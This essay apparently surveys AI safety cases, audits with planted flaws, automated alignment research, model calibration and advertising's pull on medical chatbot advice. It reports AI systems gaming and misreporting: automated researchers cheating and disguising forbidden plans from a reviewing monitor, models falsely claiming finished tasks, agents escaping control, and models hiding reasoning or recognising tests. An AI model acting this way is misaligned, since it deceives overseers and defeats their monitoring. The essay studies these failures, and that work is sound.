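A *safety case* is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that the aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. A safety case has to connect test results to a conclusion, whereas a system card can list the results and leave readers to work out what follows. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The same model may therefore need a new argument when a hospital starts using it.

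Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- *Inability*: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- *Control*: the measures around the system would stop it from causing one.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

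The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The agents that escaped at OpenAI undermined an argument from control. The third argument depends on how a model would behave in situations that nobody can safely create, and the fourth depends on how well one model can assess another.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and investigations when a model misbehaves.

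The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the technical recommendations. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set limits that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Developers should also have their own models attack the sandbox, and monitor training closely enough to pause a run before it does harm.

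The operational part makes named people responsible. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Their performance reviews should take account of the safety case and of how they respond to incidents. This gives managers a reason to look for problems, although they may still be under pressure to finish a model on time.

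These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so even a perfect safety case based on them would not show that a model is safe to deploy. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

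Some claims within a safety case are narrow enough to test. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors OpenAI appointed in November, will examine four of them. One is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Researchers can test this by giving a monitor transcripts of known attempts. The result may change with the next model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom.

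### Combining the evidence

Even if every claim in a safety case is well supported, someone still has to combine the claims into an overall judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute regard this as one of the hardest parts of the work. They call the result an *overall safety assessment*. In their main example, it is an estimate of the probability that a new model is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

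Pieces of evidence that seem independent can share a weakness. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, then runs ten tests on it. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.01%.

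Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model recognises all ten tests and behaves well throughout. Ten passes then reduce the probability of danger only to about 1.1%, roughly a hundred times higher than in the previous case, even though the test results are the same. Another hundred tests would hardly help if the model recognised those too.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods of debate, or of splitting judgements into parts, can solve this problem. A judge can check all ten test reports correctly and still wrongly treat them as independent. In one debate procedure, a model assigns probabilities to another model's subclaims. This procedure relies on small errors having little effect on the conclusion, but here a small error about a shared assumption changes the conclusion a great deal.

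Trial and error often corrects mistakes of this kind in other sciences, but an AI developer may not learn that its risk assessment was wrong until after it has released a dangerous system.

### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Looking for faults is the part of risk assessment best suited to training, because researchers can put a fault into a system and then see whether an auditor finds it.

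1. Researchers train or instruct one copy of a model to have a particular flaw, and leave another copy unchanged.
2. An auditor, who may be a person or a model, examines one of the copies without knowing which it is.
3. The auditor describes any flaw it has found, or reports that it found none.
4. The auditor gains reward for finding the planted flaw and loses reward for a false alarm.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams examined the model without knowing what the researchers had done, and three identified the hidden aim within three days. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings. Later that year, Anthropic gave the task to an automated auditor. It found the aim in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% of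 attempts when another agent pooled the results of many investigations. Auditors built on newer models may do better, but the experiments suggest that an audit's success depends on the auditor's access as well as its skill.

Those percentages are hit rates, and an auditor's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose an auditor detects 80% of flawed systems and wrongly accuses 10% of sound ones. In a test with 100 flawed systems and 100 sound ones, 80 of its 90 alarms are correct. If only 10 systems in 1,000 are flawed, just 8 of its 107 alarms are correct, and developers may start to ignore it. The mix of cases in training should therefore reflect how common flaws are in practice, or the reward should penalise false alarms more heavily.

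Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the auditor never practises on flaws nobody has imagined. A planted flaw usually has a single cause and a clear description, whereas a natural one may be a weak tendency that appears only after hours of work. OpenAI's long-running model had such a tendency. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but were leading to a result the company would not have approved.

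Developers can make the exercise more realistic by using real failures. OpenAI built tests from the incidents it had seen with the long-running model, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, go further and suggest training a model to forecast new failures. The forecaster would see what developers knew about one generation of models, predict the failures of the next, and be rewarded according to what happened. This is the most direct training signal yet proposed for predicting which harms are possible. The forecaster would have few examples to learn from, since ten generations of models give only nine transitions, and it could not learn from failures that developers never noticed.

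### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues' main experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, shows how much models can do once a failure is measurable. The team built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to reduce in smaller models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each problem, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about half an hour and shared the results.

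Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on them. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This made it hard to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. The automated researchers never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

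The leading methods reduced all ten problems, including on the hidden benchmarks, and also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted one, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because their best method came from about 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas.

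Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In some, they imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed it.

These results concern problems that someone had already identified and built a benchmark for. A hospital asking about the risks of its new system would first need someone to work out what to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

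### Research that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that first step by giving an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One paper was on the personas of language models, and the other was on detecting when data has changed in ways that could mislead a model. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on language models and further credit for experiments to answer each question. People who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

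The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled those of the original researchers. Its judgement was much worse. In the study of personas, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, it tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". An assessor who declared a system secure after six failed attacks would make the same mistake.

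The agent could also ask for criticism of its drafts. A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims when it should have changed its approach. It also gave the most damaging objections about as much weight as the many minor ones. A risk assessment with the same fault might give a danger that should stop the deployment no more emphasis than minor risks.

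Kirgis and colleagues find the gap between the criticism and the research somewhat hopeful, because a reliable critic could provide a reward for training. But both papers were poor, so the critic might reject every paper it is given. Testing the critic would require good papers as well as bad ones, just as testing an auditor would require sound systems as well as flawed ones.

The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

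### When a model assesses itself or a close relative

Developers already use models to check other models, and the two often come from the same company. Anthropic's automated researchers, the monitor that approved their code and the monitor that confirmed cases of cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The 39 confirmed cases therefore include only cheating that a copy of the same model detected. If it detected 80% of all cases, there were about 49.

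A second audit adds less when both auditors tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both. If the second auditor misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, 5% get past both. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be common among research agents, which may have the same weights, training data and training methods. An AI auditor from another company would probably share fewer of these errors, but it would still have learned from much of the same text.

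Even a loyal assessor can produce a flawed safety assessment. If people reward assessments that convince them, training will tend to remove only the mistakes they notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which models misbehaved on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A programmer can often catch such claims by running the code, but a safety assessment can't be checked that way.

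Models aren't always lenient when they assess their own work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the critic rejected papers written by the same model. However, it read each paper separately and had no reward that depended on the paper's success. Developers could keep both conditions when they use one model to assess another.

Chen and colleagues also tried using one model to improve a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% may overstate the improvement, because Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among its solutions. The audit also could not reveal problems outside the ten.

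Some plans for aligning very capable systems would repeat this step many times, with each generation helping to assess the next. The first model and every later assessment must be trustworthy, because a wrongly cleared model would help to assess its successor. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 18%.

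## What would justify relying on the answers

Patients often rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, cite the observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't know why lithium steadies moods. Doctors had good evidence that both drugs helped. If only health outcomes matter, similar evidence could justify relying on a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

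A good record is one of four grounds for relying on an adviser. The others are that the asker can check the key parts of the answer, that the adviser gains by helping the asker, and that someone is held responsible for mistakes.

| Ground for reliance | Eye surgeon | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A record on comparable questions | Results from earlier patients | Test scores and a few studies with patients, often of older versions |
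| Key parts that the asker can check | The patient can ask for the corneal measurements or a second opinion | The patient can open cited sources, but may not notice what the answer leaves out |
| Incentives that favour the asker | Reputation and professional duty, though a surgeon may earn more by operating | The developer wants users to come back, but may also sell advertising |
| Someone answerable for errors | A named person who can lose a licence or a lawsuit | A company whose responsibility for a chatbot's advice is mostly unsettled |

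The grounds for relying on an eye surgeon are also imperfect. A low complication rate shows that the surgeon operates well, but some of the patients may have been happier with glasses. Patients partly make up for this by combining different grounds for trust, for example by also getting a second opinion from a doctor who won't be paid for the operation.

### What a model's record covers

The best AI forecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within months, and AMIE has a promising one with 100 patients at a single clinic. Neither record covers advice on whether to have an optional operation.

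A track record is also a poor guide to the next answer if the answers vary a lot. In *User Beware*, several people asked AI systems for drug doses for patients with impaired kidneys. Recommendations matched the research literature 94.3% of the time for OpenEvidence, 50% for ChatGPT and 27.9% for Gemini. When the same person repeated the same prompt, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% with OpenEvidence and 469% with ChatGPT. Agreement also depended on the reference used. Claude's recommendations matched the literature 69.3% of the time but matched Lexicomp, a standard drug reference, only 27.7% of the time. The case series was small, but doses are much easier to check than advice about surgery.

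Developers also replace models every few months, and an update can change how a model behaves, as the GPT-4o update did. Such a change can reach every user at once, whereas a surgeon changes more gradually. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that a fault in a widely used system could affect hundreds of thousands of patients, while an incompetent doctor might harm dozens.

### Calibration and abstention

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if it indicates which of its claims are doubtful. Suppose a model makes ten factual claims about eye surgery, gives each one 80% confidence, and six prove true. The 20-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy could be bad luck, because a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. Luck would be a very poor explanation if only 60 of 100 such claims proved true, because a perfectly calibrated model would do that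 badly less than once in 100,000 times.

The table compares three models that make the same ten claims but state different levels of confidence. In the last column, a model gains 1 point for each true claim, loses 2 for each false one, and gets 0 for *abstaining*, or declining to make the claim.

| Stated confidence | Claims that prove true | Brier score (lower is better) | Points with abstention |
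|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.28 | −2 |
| 60% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 4 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.20 | 2 |

With these points, a claim with probability *p* of being true scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, so a model should make it only if *p* is above two-thirds. The overconfident model makes all ten claims and loses points. The second model is calibrated but can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones, so it abstains every time. The third is calibrated and can partly distinguish them. It makes five claims, four of them true, and withholds the rest.

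The right-or-wrong reward used in mathematics gives a model no credit for abstaining. A very heavy penalty for wrong answers encourages too much abstaining, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving no useful answer. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey, describes tests of whether models express uncertainty or decline to answer when a question is too hard for them. When a model abstains on a question about eye surgery, the most useful response may be to name who could answer it, such as a surgeon who can measure the patient's corneas.

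Calibration applies to the factual claims in an answer, such as the chance that an operation will cause lasting dry eye. No later result would prove "You should have the operation" true or false, so a model's 80% confidence in that advice gives the patient very little information.

### How well calibrated models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also common in people.

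One test told models only a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across the whole test, the average gap between confidence and the true chance was 3.7 percentage points for models trained to reason at length and 15.0 for ordinary chat models.

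These models are no longer the newest, and the questions had short answers. Longer answers contain many claims, so it is harder to attach a confidence to them. If ten claims each have an 80% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. A confident sentence at the top of a long answer doesn't show the reader which claim to doubt.

In medical conversations, the model may also lack relevant facts. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence during a consultation, as it received more of the relevant information. Some common methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and others ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Both kinds have known weaknesses, which were worse on medical data. Ren and colleagues conclude that a confidence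 estimate must account for how complete the information is. For example, a model could give the same reassuring answer about dry eyes ten times because the patient never mentioned using eye drops.

Training can make calibration better or worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after the later training that made it a helpful assistant. Chandak and colleagues found that, for forecasts, including a Brier score in the reward helps protect calibration.

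*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to diagnosis. The more confidence the model states in an answer, the larger its reward if the answer is right and the larger its penalty if it is wrong. The method's inventors proved that the best possible policy under this reward is perfectly calibrated. Training requires no examples of correct confidence, but it does require a record of whether each diagnosis was right.

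### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

People can rely too much on a system that is usually right. Sparrow and Hatherley describe the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave overdoses to six patients. Its operators trusted the machine over their own expertise and disregarded troubling signs. Relying too little on a system also harms patients. One patient received 37 times the right dose of an antibiotic after hospital staff ignored several computer warnings because they had seen so many irrelevant ones. Some of the clinicians in Nairobi may have made a similar mistake with AI Consult.

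To reduce over-reliance, a warning has to make people reject wrong answers more often than right ones, not just make them more suspicious of everything. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a warning makes users reject half of its answers at random. They now accept 10 wrong answers instead of 20, but they also reject 40 right ones. If they get half of the 50 rejected questions right on their own, they end up with 40 + 25 = 65 right answers, down from 80.

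*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looked for features of an answer that have this effect. People in the study first thought aloud while using a model's answers, and a larger controlled experiment followed. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. This is a problem for advice about surgery, where an answer needs an explanation to be good but can easily have one and still be bad. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, but this only helps people who notice them. Training a model to write smoother explanations might remove the inconsistencies without improving the answers.

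Clickable sources worked best. With them, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But as with Elicit's citations, readers can't tell from a link what an answer leaves out.

Evidence on stated uncertainty is less encouraging. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which highlighting uncertain words, or withholding a direct answer, made people rely less on wrong answers. These measures often slowed users down, and they didn't reliably help people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective. Good calibration is therefore not enough, since a patient told "60%" also has to use that figure sensibly when deciding.

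### Who pays for the advice

The company that trains a model chooses its reward and can profit from particular answers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, surgery was worth 0.985 and one person rated life with glasses at 0.99, so good advice was to keep the glasses. Suppose a clinic pays the company for each patient the model refers, and the payment adds 0.01 to the reward for recommending surgery. That reward becomes 0.995, so training now favours the operation for this person, even if the answer contains nothing false.

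Advertising creates a milder version of this conflict. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's assurances that it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, that ads don't influence answers, and that it doesn't give users' conversations to advertisers.

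OpenAI at first prohibited all healthcare advertisements. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the company's rules between March and August. According to AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT*, OpenAI now considers American advertisements for hospitals, health insurance and consumer medical devices case by case. It still bars claims about treating a condition and keeps advertisements out of health conversations it considers sensitive or personal. A user might see a hospital advertisement when asking where to buy cheaper glasses, but no advertisement when asking whether to have eye surgery.

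An advertisement can change a model's advice if it reaches the model. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a Mount Sinai experiment on 12 models and 33 clinical cases. The researchers gave each model a case and a choice of treatments, either alone or after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

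The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers. When they chose the advertised drug, their reasons repeated 53% of the advertisement's claims, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026). A patient reading those reasons usually couldn't tell that they drew on an advertisement.

In this experiment, researchers put advertisements into the model's input, which mostly shifted its choice between medically acceptable treatments and didn't clearly increase recommendations of poor drugs. Preference-sensitive decisions are by definition choices between acceptable options, so a reviewer who checked only for medical errors would miss the influence. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of ChatGPT's input, so the experiment doesn't show that they change ChatGPT's answers, but it does show why that separation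 matters.

Users can partly defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on these recommendations, using 12 models. Adding a user instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in every model, but didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. Users also have to suspect a conflict of interest before they think of adding the instruction.

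Companies can also spend money to influence answers without buying advertisements. Crossman and colleagues, who write about eye care, warn that a clinic could flood the internet with articles and reviews praising itself, and that models would then repeat the praise. Search engines show several sources to compare, whereas a chatbot may combine them into one confident reply about where to have an operation. The reply would carry no advertising label, because nobody paid the chatbot's developer.

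Subscriptions reduce a company's dependence on advertisers, though the two sources of income are connected. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses a company that sells plans with different amounts of advertising and different quality of answers. In its model, advertising makes an assistant less useful, for example by favouring a less suitable product, but a better assistant makes the advertising more valuable. A company may therefore have good reason both to improve an assistant and to sell influence over it. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and proposed a ban on chatbot advertising to minors.

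### Rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains when software that advises clinicians falls outside the definition of a device. It must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
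- It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition makes one of the four grounds for reliance a legal test. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software, the studies that tested it and any missing information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because the clinician would probably have no time to check. The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that recommends a single option. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

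Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software. The definition also depends on what the software is for, which makes a general chatbot hard to classify because someone could ask it about both eye surgery and holiday plans.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It is considering assessing them somewhat like doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says developers would first test a device's clinical knowledge, communication and safety outside the clinic, then show that it works in real or realistic conditions. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or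 with a median clinician. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

A panel of surgeons could judge whether a model detects a thin cornea, but it would be a poor standard for the final recommendation because surgeons' opinions vary, as the Ohio figures suggested. Monitoring would also miss many bad recommendations, because patients never find out how the other choice would have gone.

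The FDA is also asking whether an answer is less of an instruction if it tells patients to talk to their doctor, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). These are only questions so far, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. Patients, clinicians and companies submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

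The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, European patients can't count on these protections, though medical device laws still apply.

### Liability and outside audits

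A model can't lose a lawsuit or a licence for negligent advice, as a surgeon can, so responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. If a clinician uses the model, the clinician still makes the recommendation and is the obvious person to hold responsible. If a patient asks a chatbot at home, no licensed professional is involved. One man is suing OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice, according to a video that accompanies CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*.

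Lawsuits work best against errors that somebody can prove. If a chatbot told someone with thin corneas that the operation was safe for them, the saved conversation would be better evidence than a patient's memory of an appointment. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot had made surgery sound slightly too attractive to someone who would have been better off keeping their glasses. Susan's unwanted breast operation never counted as an error either.

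Outside auditors can find problems that no single patient could see. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend that developers test systems with and without promotional material, and an auditor could do the same. An auditor could also ask about surgery on behalf of a thousand invented patients and check whether the recommendations change when only the patients' values change. The outside audits described earlier, such as Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, test for other dangers, so a good result would give a patient no reason to trust ChatGPT's advice about surgery. Auditors whom a developer appoints also have an incentive to report favorably if they hope to be appointed again.

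### Decisions that people may want to keep

Some people object to delegating certain decisions even to an adviser with an excellent record, sound incentives and someone to answer for its errors. One reason, given by Sparrow and Hatherley, is that a flourishing life plausibly includes practical wisdom, which involves reasoning about one's own ends. A person would not be better off if an AI system did all of this reasoning for them. Choosing between wearing glasses and accepting a small risk to one's sight is a minor case of such reasoning, but someone who delegates every such choice may get worse at making them.

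They also argue that people deserve reasons they can evaluate when a decision affects how others treat them. This matters more for the hospital considering a system to decide which patients to see first. A patient who waits longer because the system handles their language badly can reasonably ask why the hospital accepted that. Replying that the model rated the risk as acceptable doesn't answer the question, even if the model is usually right.

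Mühlhoff (*What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, 2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgement people hand over and how much control they keep over the information the model uses. He applies this to automated grading in schools and contract termination in public administration, where the software's design can hide how much judgement people have delegated. In his view, people may use a model as a tool if they keep their own judgement and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it; otherwise, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication".

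Defenders of AI advice can accept all of these conditions and still argue that advice need not replace judgement. A model could explain the risks of eye surgery, ask what bothers the person about glasses, and work out the level of risk at which surgery would stop being worthwhile for them. The person would then decide. This might exercise their judgement more than a short appointment with a surgeon who just recommends the operation. Some well-informed patients also prefer to let their doctor decide, and it would be paternalistic to forbid that choice.

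The reply is weaker for the hospital, because the managers can keep their own judgement without giving the affected patients any say. For the person in glasses, it depends on whether people treat the answer as advice. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts about an imagined operation, then advising one group to have it and the other not to. If nearly everyone followed the advice, whatever they had said beforehand about glasses and dry eyes, the model would in effect be making the decision.
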